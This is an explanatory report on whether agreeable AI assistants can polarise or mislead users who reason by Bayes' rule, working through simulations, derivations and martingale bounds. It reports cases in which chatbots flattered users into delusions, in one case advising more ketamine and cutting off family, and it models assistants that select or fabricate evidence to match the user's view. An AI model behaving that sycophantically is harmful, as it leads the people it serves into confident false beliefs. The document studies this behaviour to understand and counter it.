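# Can perfectly rational users be polarized by an agreeable AI assistant?

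## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. It arises because developers train these systems partly on human ratings, and people give good ratings to answers they find agreeable. The question is whether an agreeable assistant could push its users towards extreme or false opinions even if they reasoned without mistakes.

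The question grew out of press reports in 2025 about people who became certain of outlandish things during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to think he lived in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days and believed he had found a formula that could take down the internet, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*. He stopped believing this after he asked a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, about it, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives* (2026).

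Illness seems to matter in many of these cases. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical center involved patients in a first episode of psychosis. Bad reasoning is another obvious explanation, but in February 2026 Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argued in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that good reasoning would not have been enough protection. They simulated conversations between an agreeable chatbot and a user who makes no errors of inference, and some of the simulated users still became 99% sure of something false. In the same month Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derived a related result mathematically and tested its predictions on 557 people. The Decoder put the claim strongly in *Sycophantic AI chatbots can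 break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, which referred to "even perfectly rational users", although Chandra and colleagues had run simulations rather than formally proved the result. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "perfectly rational" means and on what is supposed to happen to the user.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The credence she has before some new piece of evidence is her prior, and the one she has afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, fixes how to get from one to the other. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its negation. A credence of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, a credence of 60% to odds of 1.5, and a credence of 99% to odds of 99. In these terms the rule is a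 single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how strongly a person believes the claim.

A simplified version of the example in Chandra and colleagues shows how this works. A user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and at first she finds the two equally probable. Each day she sees news about the question, and each item independently points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5. Suppose she reads a reassuring headline, such as one about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism. A reassuring headline has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is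 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. Her odds that vaccines are safe go from 1 to 1.5, and her credence goes from 50% to 60%.

A second reassuring headline raises the odds to 2.25 and her credence to 69%. Her credence is 88% after five, just under 99% after eleven, and above 99% after twelve, when the odds are 1.5^12, or about 130. An alarming headline multiplies the odds by 2/3, which exactly cancels one reassuring headline. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so thirty reassuring headlines and eighteen alarming ones leave her with the same credence as twelve reassuring ones alone.

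Each headline is weak evidence, so a user learns the truth slowly from an impartial source that passes headlines on as they come. On average, three of every five headlines point to the truth and two point away from it, so she needs about sixty before those pointing to the truth lead by twelve. Bad luck can still mislead her, but the chance that she ever falls twelve headlines behind, and so becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer, is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. An assistant that sends her only headlines supporting the side she already favors shifts her confidence as much in twelve messages as sixty impartial ones would on average, whether or not she is right, provided she still multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each message.

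Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, as plausible values, and found that the pattern of their results did not depend strongly on them. The example does assume that everyone knows how much weight to give a headline. Brooks had no such figure to go by when he read a chatbot's praise of his mathematics.

### What counts as sycophancy

For questions about belief, it is useful to define sycophancy narrowly, as an assistant's tendency to choose what it says to support the view the user has voiced. Suppose a user says she is having doubts about the flu shot, and that day's news includes a study that found no link between the shot and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial assistant picks one of the two at random to tell her. A factual sycophant says only true things but picks those that best support the user's view, so it tells her about the allergic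 reaction. A fabricating sycophant supports her view with any claim, true or false, so it can also tell her that the study did find a link.

Neither kind of sycophant has a position on vaccines. If the user had said she thought vaccines were safe, the same rule would have produced the reassuring study. Any certainty she reaches is an unplanned result of the back-and-forth between her opinions and the replies. Real assistants do not flatter in every reply, so Chandra and colleagues give theirs a sycophancy rate, π, the share of replies chosen to support the user's view rather than impartially. At π = 0, the assistant is always impartial.

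In Batista and Griffiths's model, the assistant draws examples at random from those one would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the single most persuasive item. In both models, what the user hears depends on what she has said, which is what matters for the argument.

Researchers also use the word for other behaviors, such as praising the user's abilities, validating her feelings and softening criticism. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviors qualify. The choice of definition can change how models rank. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but the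 least sycophantic on one that tests for social validation and acceptance of the user's framing. The narrow definition is fairly uncontroversial, since the experts broadly agreed that presenting information selectively to support a user's opinion is sycophantic. Their doubts were mostly about tone, deference and withheld criticism.

A better reason than consensus for leaving flattering tone aside is that praise for a user's intelligence is not evidence about vaccines, so a Bayesian would not change her credence because of it. People may respond similarly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes an experiment on political attitudes by Steve Rathje and colleagues. When chatbots supplied facts, the agreeable one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did, but the researchers found no such difference when chatbots supplied no facts.

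Not all agreement is sycophantic, even on the narrow definition. A user's opinion can carry information, so an assistant may be right to give it some weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as the standard for how far an assistant should move toward the user's opinion. This report instead applies the rule to the user.

### Three meanings of "polarized"

The word "polarized" covers at least three outcomes, and an argument that establishes one of them can leave the others open.

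Predictable drift is movement of a credence in a direction that the person herself could expect beforehand. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, gives the example of someone with a puzzling pain who is considering spending an hour searching online for causes. She can tell in advance that she will come away more worried. A shift that only an onlooker could forecast does not count. For example, two Bayesians who trust different sources can move further apart on learning the same fact. An onlooker who knows that they are about to learn it can forecast the split, but they cannot, because as far as they know they might learn the opposite.

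In standard Bayesian theory, a rational person never expects her credence to rise or fall on average. This is the martingale property: her present credence equals the average of the credences she might have later, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is. The vaccine example satisfies this property because the user, at 50%, thinks the next headline is as likely to be alarming as reassuring. She is therefore equally likely, by her own estimate, to move to 40% or 60%, which average to 50%.

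A second sense of the word concerns groups, whose members can spread apart while their average stays the same. For example, if a thousand people start at 50%, and half finish near 99% and half near 1%, the mean is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths proved a result of this sort for users who trust a sycophantic assistant. Averaged over all such users, the credence in each hypothesis stays what it was before the conversation, while each user grows surer of whatever she guessed at the start. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with human participants, also measures polarization in this sense. It compares people who first leaned towards a higher choice with people who leaned towards a lower one, and tests whether talking to an assistant pushes the two groups further apart, which can happen without anyone being wrong.

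Confident error is a credence above a high threshold, such as 99%, in something false. Chandra and colleagues count cases of it, which they call "catastrophic delusional spiraling", and it is the outcome closest to what happened to Torres and Brooks. It can affect a single person, with no group to compare her to. Even an impartial source sometimes causes it, so the important figure is how much sycophancy raises the rate above that baseline.

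In the group of a thousand, half the users are in confident error and the spread is nearly as wide as it can be. Yet if they all trusted the assistant, none of them expected to move in either direction. Someone who reads only one side's newspapers and goes from 50% to 60%, as she expected, has drifted predictably but is still far from certain. If an assistant led every user to the same false belief, they would all be in error with no spread between them.

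### Three demands on a perfectly rational user

A perfectly rational person must at least update by Bayes' rule. The rule specifies how she combines her prior with a likelihood ratio, but not where that ratio comes from.

On a stricter reading, she must also have a correct picture of her source. The figure of 1.5 for a headline is right only if the assistant passes on news impartially. If it is instead a fabricating sycophant with π = 1, then once the user has voiced doubts about vaccines, she will receive an alarming claim whatever the truth is. The claim is equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence should not change. If she treats the claim as an impartial report, she will get the wrong answer even though she multiplies correctly. Statisticians call her picture of the source a misspecified model, meaning that it doesn't include the way the evidence is actually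 produced. Batista and Griffiths make this condition explicit. Their reasoner goes wrong because she assumes that the examples come from the world, when they come from her own hypothesis.

Naive and informed users both update by Bayes' rule. A naive user takes the assistant to be impartial, while an informed user knows that it may be sycophantic and estimates how often it is. The naive user gives sycophancy a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, so even a thousand agreeable replies in a row would not make her suspicious. That is a strong assumption to make about an ideal reasoner, although her error can be defended as a mistake of fact rather than of reasoning, since people can reasonably hold false beliefs about sources.

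The remaining requirement is that she know what her evidence supports. Standard models assume this, which does no harm in the vaccine example because the weight of every headline is given. Dorst argues that rational people often cannot meet this requirement. He illustrates this with a puzzle in which a person sees a string of letters with gaps and must judge whether any English word fits. Someone who finds a word knows that she should be certain, but someone who finds none does not know how confident to be, since there may be no such word or she may have missed it. Evidence of this kind is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person can be unsure whether her response to it is the rational one.

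Much of the disagreement about agreeable assistants comes from combining these meanings in different ways. Chandra and colleagues, like Batista and Griffiths, start with a user who satisfies Bayes' rule but has the wrong picture of her source, and they find spread and confident error. In the standard Bayesian reply, she has the right picture and the question is whether her beliefs drift predictably, which the martingale property rules out. Dorst drops the assumption that she always knows what her evidence supports, which makes predictable drift possible again for a user who is, on his account, still rational. All of these claims can be true together. But no choice of definitions will settle the dispute over the informed user, because Chandra and colleagues report that she too falls into confident error more often with a moderately sycophantic assistant than with an impartial one.

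## The view that an agreeable assistant misleads even ideal reasoners

On this view, a user who wants only the truth and applies Bayes' rule correctly can still go wrong if her assistant picks its replies to suit her opinion. She doesn't have to select the evidence herself, as she does in the usual explanations of stubborn false beliefs. People tend to test a hunch by looking for cases that would fit it, and Batista and Griffiths point out that search engines make this worse, because someone who types "caffeine health risks" gets pages about risks.

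Chandra and colleagues support this view with simulations, and Batista and Griffiths support it with a short derivation. In both analyses, some users end up certain of something false, but they are not always the same users, because the two simulated or modeled assistants choose their replies differently.

### One round of conversation

Chandra and colleagues model a conversation as a series of identical rounds. Each round has four steps:

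1. The user voices a view, which she draws at random from her credence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70% of rounds and voices doubts in the other 30%.
2. The assistant sees k facts that bear on the question. In the vaccine example these are the day's headlines, and the user does not see them.
3. The assistant picks one thing to report, such as "the new study found no link with autism".
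4. The user updates her credence by Bayes' rule, on the understanding that the assistant picked a headline at random and reported it accurately.

The assistants differ only in the third step. An impartial assistant picks one of the k facts at random. A sycophantic assistant picks the reply that would make the user most confident in the view she has just voiced. If H\* is that view, it picks the reply ρ that maximizes p(H\* | ρ), calculated as the user would calculate it. A fabricating sycophant can choose any possible reply, while a factual sycophant can choose only from the k true ones. In each round the assistant is sycophantic with probability π.

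Chandra and colleagues simulated a world in which vaccines are safe and each headline supports this with probability 3/5. They set k at 2 and started every user at 50% confidence that vaccines are safe. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a confident error if the user ever became 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

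As in the earlier example, the naive user becomes 99% sure of one side once the replies for it lead by twelve. An impartial assistant gives her a reassuring reply 60% of the time, whatever she thinks. With a fabricating sycophant at π = 0.8, that figure is 52% when she is undecided, 84% when she is 90% sure that vaccines are safe, and 20% when she is 90% sure that they are dangerous. If a run of bad luck leaves her 90% sure that they are dangerous, she therefore hears four alarming replies for every reassuring one, although most of the real news is reassuring. Her doubts grow, she voices them more often, and a larger share of the replies becomes alarming.

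### How often naive users reach confident error

Confident error was rare in the simulations when the assistant was impartial. It was significantly more common at π = 0.1, when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and its rate rose with π, reaching one half at π = 1. Chandra and colleagues also plotted ten randomly chosen conversations at π = 0.8. Some of the users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood, though all had started from the same credence and lived in the same world.

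Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and 5,000 conversations for each π. The rate of confident error was again near zero with an impartial assistant, but it was 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1. Konigsberg counted only users who were at least 99% sure of the falsehood when the conversation ended, which is a stricter test than counting anyone who ever reached that level. Most of these users therefore stayed certain of the falsehood instead of later moving to the truth.

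The figure is one half at π = 1 because every reply follows the user's opinion and none depends on the world. Nothing favors the truth, so a user who starts at 50% is equally likely to end up on either side. Chandra and colleagues add that the side depends on the opinion she first expresses, but this is only partly true. After one agreeable reply, her credence in that opinion is 60%. She voices each view with a probability equal to her credence in it, so she still has a 40% chance of voicing the opposite view next. The model's probabilities imply that about 74% of users end up certain of the view they voiced first, and the rest change sides.

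The rates depend on the settings, and are lower when users start out more confident of the truth or must pass a threshold higher than 99%. The simulations can support comparisons between assistants, which hold under such changes. The rates are not estimates for real conversations, because the simulations cover only one yes-or-no question and headlines of a known weight.

### Fabrication without flattery

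A fabricating sycophant makes claims up and fits them to the user's opinion, and either could be what misleads her. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues simulated an assistant that fabricates at random. In each round, with probability π, it picks a topic and invents a finding by the equivalent of a coin toss, regardless of what the user has said. Otherwise it is impartial.

The random fabricator is a good control because, at any given π, it passes on the same amount of real news as the sycophant. While the user is undecided, their replies also have the same probabilities, since the sycophant is then equally likely to give either reply. The two differ only once she leans to one side, because the sycophant's replies then favor that side.

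Random fabrication was also harmful, because it dilutes the real information and makes the user more likely to be misled by bad luck. But at every π above zero, confident error was significantly more common with the sycophant. At π = 1, the random fabricator moves the user one step towards or away from the truth with equal probability in each round. Twelve net steps away from the truth bring her to 99% confidence in the false claim, and the chance that this happens within 100 rounds is about 23%, compared with 50% for the sycophant. The gap would probably be wider if Chandra and colleagues had measured users' final beliefs, because a user who reaches 99% by chance may well move back, whereas the sycophant keeps agreeing with her once she is there.

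In the model, then, the link between her opinion and the replies causes harm beyond that caused by false information. This is good evidence about the cause of the error in the simulations, but it doesn't show how much of what happened to people such as Eugene Torres had the same cause.

### Flattery with true facts only

Making assistants accurate would solve only part of the problem. Many systems already look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, which reduces the number of invented claims. But a developer can add this to an assistant and still train it to win the user's approval, and the factual sycophant represents that combination.

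There was some reason to expect the assistant's selection of reports to be harmless. Over 100 rounds the user hears 100 true reports, and the assistant can only choose from the day's news. Chandra and colleagues thought that chance variation in the news and in the user's own statements might outweigh the effect of the selection.

With an assistant that reports only accurate headlines, the rate of confident error was lower than with either kind of fabricator, but it still rose with π, and the increase was already significant at π = 0.1. An example with two headlines a day shows why. Suppose a user is nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous and says so in almost every round. At π = 1, the assistant gives her an alarming headline unless both headlines are reassuring, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She therefore hears alarming news in 64% of rounds, although only 40% of all headlines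 are alarming. A user who is nearly certain that vaccines are safe hears reassuring news in 84% of rounds. Both users therefore seem to get steady confirmation from accurate reports.

These chances imply that at π = 1 about one user in seven becomes confident in a false belief with the factual sycophant, compared with one in two with the fabricating sycophant. Accuracy therefore greatly reduces the problem in this model but doesn't remove it. The factual sycophant also did less damage than the assistant that made things up at random.

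The same ordering appears when the user passes on her beliefs. Konigsberg added a second stage to the model, in which the user has ten exchanges with a listener who takes her for an ordinary honest informant. In each exchange, she reports an item of the kind her current beliefs lead her to expect. Compared with when the user's assistant had been impartial, the listener's average credence in the truth ended up 11.4 percentage points lower when it had been a full-time fabricating sycophant and 1.6 points lower when it had been a full-time factual one.

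### Why agreeable examples teach nothing on average

Batista and Griffiths can work out the result in their model for any number of hypotheses and any kind of evidence. This lets them show how general the pattern is, which simulations with one set of numbers can't do.

Their user has a credence p(h) in each hypothesis h. She picks one hypothesis, h\*, at random, with probability equal to her credence in it, and tells the assistant about it. The assistant replies with an example d drawn from p(d | h\*), the distribution of examples if h\* were true. An impartial assistant would ignore h\* and draw its examples from the world. With impartial examples, the user's credence concentrates over time on the hypothesis that best predicts what the world produces. If one of her hypotheses is exactly right, her credence in it approaches 1.

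The question is what happens to her credence on average when the examples come from h\*. For any hypothesis h, the average posterior is

Σ<sub>d</sub> [ p(d | h) p(h) / Σ<sub>h′</sub> p(d | h′) p(h′) ] × Σ<sub>h\*</sub> p(d | h\*) p(h\*)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule, which gives her posterior in h after she sees d. The part after the multiplication sign is how often d turns up, given that she draws h\* from her credences and the assistant draws d from h\*. This is the same sum as the one in the denominator, with a different letter for the hypothesis. The two cancel, which leaves

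Σ<sub>d</sub> p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

because the probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1. Her average posterior in every hypothesis is exactly her prior.

Suppose the user in the vaccine example is 60% sure that vaccines are safe. With probability 0.6 she voices that view, and the assistant then draws a reassuring example with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 she voices doubts, and it then draws a reassuring example with probability 0.4. She therefore gets a reassuring example 52% of the time, which raises her confidence to 69%, and an alarming one 48% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. Her average confidence stays at 60%. If vaccines are safe, an impartial assistant would have given her a reassuring example 60% of the time and raised her average confidence to 61.5%. With the agreeable assistant, she misses that small step towards the truth in every round.

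The truth about vaccines appears nowhere in the calculation. The average would be 60% even if vaccines were dangerous.

### Redrawing the hypothesis or keeping it

The average would also stay unchanged if no user ever changed her mind. What happens to a single user depends on what she tells the assistant in later rounds, and Batista and Griffiths discuss two possibilities.

In one version she draws a new hypothesis each round from her updated credences, as the user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations does. Batista and Griffiths show that the calculation above applies again in each round, so the average over users never moves. One can go further and ask what her whole series of examples looks like. The probability that her first example is d₁ is Σ<sub>h</sub> p(h) p(d₁ | h). After it she has new credences, she draws her next hypothesis from those, and the assistant draws d₂ to match. Multiplying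 the probabilities of the two steps gives

p(d₁, d₂) = Σ<sub>h</sub> p(h) p(d₁ | h) p(d₂ | h)

and the same pattern continues for longer series. But this is also the formula for a quite different procedure, in which someone picks one world at random according to the user's starting credences and then shows her nothing but honest data from that world. For a user who starts at 50%, for example, the chance of two reassuring examples in a row is 0.5 × 0.52, or 26%. Honest data from a world picked by a coin toss gives the average of 36% and 16%, which is also 26%.

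An ideal reasoner who gets enough honest data from a world becomes certain that it is the actual world. So the user ends up certain of some hypothesis, and her chance of ending up certain of any particular one equals the credence she gave it at the start. Her chance of becoming certain of a falsehood is therefore 10% if she began 90% sure of the truth, and 90% if she began 10% sure of it.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the general theorem behind this in 1949. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) describes it as a procedure in which you draw a data point from your current predictions, update on it as if it were real, and repeat. Each run settles on a definite answer, and over many runs the answers have the same distribution as your starting beliefs. The paper uses this procedure deliberately, to show how uncertain a statistician still is about a quantity.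 The user of an agreeable assistant follows the same procedure without knowing it, and believes she has discovered the answer she settles on.

The theorem requires that different hypotheses predict different data, since otherwise no amount of evidence could separate them. It also guarantees success only when the truth is drawn from the prior. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) reports that critics consider this a serious weakness, because a researcher with a badly chosen prior gets no guarantee. That condition is met here because the "world" in the conversation is drawn from the user's credences, however poor they are.

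In the other version, the user draws a hypothesis once and reports it in every round. All her examples then come from that hypothesis, so her credence converges on her first guess, by the same reasoning as for impartial data. Her overall chance of ending up at any given hypothesis is the same as when she redraws each round, because she picked her guess according to her starting credences. This is a slightly odd picture of a conversation, though, because she keeps reporting her first guess even when the examples happen to favor another hypothesis.

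The two versions differ mainly in how much the first guess matters. Among users who start at 50% and redraw each round, only 52% end up certain of the view they voiced first. One sampled example is weak evidence, so after it a user is almost as likely to settle on the other side. The fabricating sycophant from the simulations falls between the two versions on this measure. Unlike both, it always gives the user the strongest support it can, so it pushes her further towards whichever side she already leans to. This protects users who start on the right side but harms the others.

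| Assistant and user | Users who end certain of the view they voiced first, starting at 50% | Users who end certain of the falsehood, starting 69% sure of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the user's hypothesis, redrawn each round | 52% | 31% |
| Examples from the user's hypothesis, kept throughout | 100% | 31% |
| Fabricating sycophant at π = 1, view redrawn each round | 74% | 10% |

For the fabricating sycophant, "certain" here means 99% sure. Among users who start out 69% sure of the falsehood, about 90% become certain of it with this assistant, compared with 69% with an assistant that samples examples.

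When the assistant samples examples from a naive user's redrawn hypothesis, she cannot detect the flattery from the replies alone, however long the conversation. She expects honest data from a world she is unsure about, and the series of examples has exactly the probabilities she expects. The only sign of flattery is that the replies tend to match what she has just said, and she has no reason to check for that because she takes the assistant to be impartial.

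### What the researchers conclude, and what they assume

Chandra and colleagues argue that developers and policymakers should stop treating delusional spiraling as a sign of lazy or irrational thinking. They also say developers and policymakers should address sycophancy directly, since reducing false claims is not enough, and should not expect warnings to users to solve the problem. In further simulations, some users who knew about sycophancy still became confident in false beliefs, though far fewer did. To show why a small rate matters, they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That calculation is fair for a rate measured in real users, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a rate from the simulations.

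Batista and Griffiths trace the problem to training, which rewards assistants for matching people's values but also gives them an incentive "to align with our views". They don't recommend that assistants ignore what users think, since someone writing a story usually wants suggestions that fit her idea. The harm comes when she wants an independent opinion, for instance to check a diagnosis or a social norm, and gets her own opinion back as evidence. They also suggest that sycophancy may have several causes besides the pursuit of good ratings. An assistant may treat a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to confirm it, or it may simply continue the conversation in the way that best fits what came before. Developers would need to know which cause is responsible to remove the sycophancy without making the assistant less helpful.

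The lesson about irrationality also depends on Chandra and colleagues' assumption that their ideal user is an upper limit on how well people could resist. If she succumbs, they reason, real people should do worse. This is reasonable for mistakes in weighing evidence that push people towards agreement, but not for every departure from the ideal. Someone who ignores everything a chatbot tells her is a poor Bayesian, but the chatbot can't mislead her. Someone who gives each headline too little weight will take longer to reach 99%. Real users may also be more suspicious than the naive user, who never doubts the assistant. Torres realized that his chatbot was flattering him, according to The Decoder, although this did not protect him.

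All the naive-user results, in the simulations and in the derivation, assume that the user believes the assistant is impartial. If she knew that its examples came from her own hypothesis, she would ignore them. She could still learn from the factual sycophant, but she would have to weigh its headlines differently. Suppose she has voiced doubts about vaccines and the assistant, at π = 1, replies with an alarming headline. It can do so 84% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 64% of the time if they are safe, so the headline should multiply her odds that they are dangerous by about 1.3. A reassuring headline would mean that the assistant had nothing alarming to offer, so it should multiply her odds that they are safe by 2.25. The naive user multiplies by 1.5 in both cases, only because she believes that the assistant picks its headlines at random. She therefore gives too much weight to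 news that agrees with her and too little to news that doesn't.

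## The view that a correctly informed user cannot be moved in a predictable direction

According to standard Bayesian theory, the naive user becomes polarized only because of her one false belief, that the assistant picks its headlines at random. If a user knows the assistant's response policy (the rule by which it chooses what to say), including its sycophancy rate π, she can never expect it to raise or lower her credence on average, whatever the policy is. If she starts with 50% credence in a false claim, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of it is at most 1 in 99.

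Such a user knows more than the informed user of Chandra and colleagues' simulations, who has to estimate π.

### The proper weight of a reply

A correctly informed user still multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio, but she calculates that ratio from the assistant's actual policy. When a full-time factual sycophant had two headlines to pick from, a reply that agreed with her multiplied her odds by about 1.3 and one that contradicted her divided them by 2.25, so one contrary reply cancelled about three agreeable ones.

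The more facts the assistant can choose from, the weaker the evidence its agreement provides. With ten headlines a day, it could almost always find an alarming one for a user who has voiced doubts about vaccines, so an alarming reply should multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by only 1.006. It would give a reassuring reply only if all ten headlines were reassuring, so that reply should multiply her odds that vaccines are safe by 1.5^10, or about 58.

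The same method gives the weights for other assistants that see two headlines, again for a user who has just voiced doubts:

| Assistant | An alarming reply multiplies her odds of "dangerous" by | A reassuring reply multiplies her odds of "safe" by |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Factual sycophant, π = 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.71 |
| Factual sycophant, π = 1 | 1.31 | 2.25 |
| Fabricating sycophant, π = 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
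| Fabricating sycophant, π = 1 | 1 | (never happens) |

An assistant that fabricates never contradicts the user when it is being sycophantic, so a contrary reply must be impartial and deserves its full weight of 1.5. A user who knows that the assistant always fabricates stays at 50% however long she talks to it.

A correctly informed user learns slightly more from the full-time factual sycophant than from an impartial assistant. If vaccines are safe and she starts at 50%, one reply from the sycophant raises her credence in the truth to 52.6% on average, compared with 52% for a headline picked at random. The sycophant looks at both headlines before it replies, so its choice carries some information about the pair. A naive user who hears the same replies can end up certain of a falsehood.

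### Why she cannot expect to drift

The martingale property, that a Bayesian's present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to have later, takes one line to prove. Let p(d) be the probability she gives to receiving reply d, and p(h | d) the credence she would then have in hypothesis h. Her expected later credence is

Σ<sub>d</sub> p(d) p(h | d) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

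The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. The argument applies again after every reply, so it covers conversations of any length. It holds however the assistant chooses its replies, since p(d | h) already includes any flattery or invention.

Dorst gives an intuitive reason for the property in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. A Bayesian defers to her better-informed future self, so if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would have reason to be more confident now.

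The property concerns averages, so a user may still know which way she will probably move. One example is the user who is 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous, has voiced doubts and knows she is talking to a full-time factual sycophant. She gives a 74% probability to an alarming reply, which would raise her credence to 56.8%, and a 26% probability to a reassuring one, which would lower it to 30.8%. She will probably become more worried, but the possible fall is larger than the possible rise, so her expected credence is still 50%.

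The probabilities in the proof are the user's own predictions, so a naive user also expects no drift, but her predictions are wrong. Suppose she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Because she believes the assistant is impartial, she thinks there is a 52% chance that the next headline will be alarming. If the assistant is in fact always sycophantic and fabricates its headlines, the chance is 60%, and her average credence after the reply will be 61.5%. The martingale property describes what she expects, but it also describes what will happen to her only if she is right about how the assistant behaves.

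Even when this view is right, someone who knows more than the user can predict how her beliefs will change. An onlooker who has read the day's headlines and heard what the user said can work out what the full-time factual sycophant will reply. An onlooker who knows only that vaccines are safe expects the user's credence that they are dangerous to fall from 50% to 47.4% on average. In general, an onlooker who knows the truth expects a correctly informed user to move towards it, or at worst not to move.

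### At most one chance in 99

The martingale property alone doesn't rule out confident error, because a user who starts at 50% could end at 99% half the time and at 1% the other half, which still averages 50%. A related fact about odds does limit confident error.

Suppose vaccines are safe, and let O be the user's present odds that they are dangerous. Reply d turns up with probability p(d | safe) and multiplies her odds by p(d | dangerous)/p(d | safe). Her average odds after the next reply are

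Σ<sub>d</sub> p(d | safe) × O × p(d | dangerous)/p(d | safe) = O × Σ<sub>d</sub> p(d | dangerous) = O

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same short proof for a general comparison of two models. If some replies could occur only when vaccines were dangerous, her average odds after a reply would be lower than O. So if vaccines are safe, her odds that they are dangerous do not rise on average.

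Now suppose she starts at odds of 1 and stops listening as soon as her odds in favor of the falsehood reach 99, a credence of 99%. Her average odds when the conversation ends are still at most 1. The conversations in which she reaches 99 contribute at least 99 times their probability to that average, and the rest contribute at least 0 because odds are never negative. So the probability that she reaches 99 is at most 1/99, or about 1.01%.

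The general result is Ville's inequality, named after Jean Ville, who introduced martingales into probability theory in his 1939 thesis. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, describe his idea using a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets at fair rates and never risks more than that dollar. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) states that the gambler's chance of *ever* doubling the money is at most 50%. The user's odds on a falsehood behave like the gambler's fortune. She would have to multiply them by 99, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 99.

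For a user who starts with credence q in the falsehood, and a threshold t above q, the same argument gives

chance of ever reaching t ≤ [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − t) / t]

If the user starts out 10% sure of the falsehood, her chance of ever reaching 99% is at most 0.11%. If she starts out 90% sure, it is at most 9.1%, so the bound is much weaker for someone who already firmly believes the falsehood.

The statistician D. Kerridge published a bound of this kind in 1963. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, fills in the steps, extends the bound to unequal priors, and emphasizes that it doesn't depend on when sampling stops. An assistant that waited to end the conversation until the user was 99% confident in a falsehood would, in most cases, wait forever. The philosopher Pruss (2012) makes a similar argument, using an inequality he credits to Richard Royall's book *Statistical Evidence*.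 He shows that a Bayesian with correct likelihoods cannot be sure to converge on a falsehood, though she may fail to converge on the truth if the evidence becomes uninformative fast enough. A user who knows that the assistant always fabricates is an extreme example, since she isn't misled but learns nothing.

In the vaccine example with an impartial assistant, the actual rate is 0.77%, which is close to the bound. The gap arises because her odds move in steps and jump from 86 to 130, passing 99. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) turns the inequality into an exact equation with a term for this overshoot. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the inequality is "quite tight" in practice.

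Half of the naive users who talked to a full-time fabricating sycophant reached confident error, about fifty times the rate the bound allows. They started at 50% and applied Bayes' rule correctly, so the only condition they failed to meet was understanding the assistant correctly. The bound on confident error holds for any prior, although the limit depends on the prior. Doob's theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that a reasoner will learn the truth, but only if the truth is drawn from her prior.

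### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues nevertheless argue that knowing the assistant's strategy does not fully protect a user, and they compare their informed user to a judge in a well-known economic model. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that a persuader can often influence a rational person by choosing what evidence to produce, even when that person knows exactly how the persuader chose it.

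In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both begin 30% sure that a defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she becomes at least 50% sure. Without evidence, she would convict nobody. If an investigation revealed the whole truth, she would convict 30% of defendants.

The prosecutor can do better with a less precise investigation. He designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The law requires him to report the result in full, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. When she sees an incriminating result, she correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows only 30 are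 guilty.

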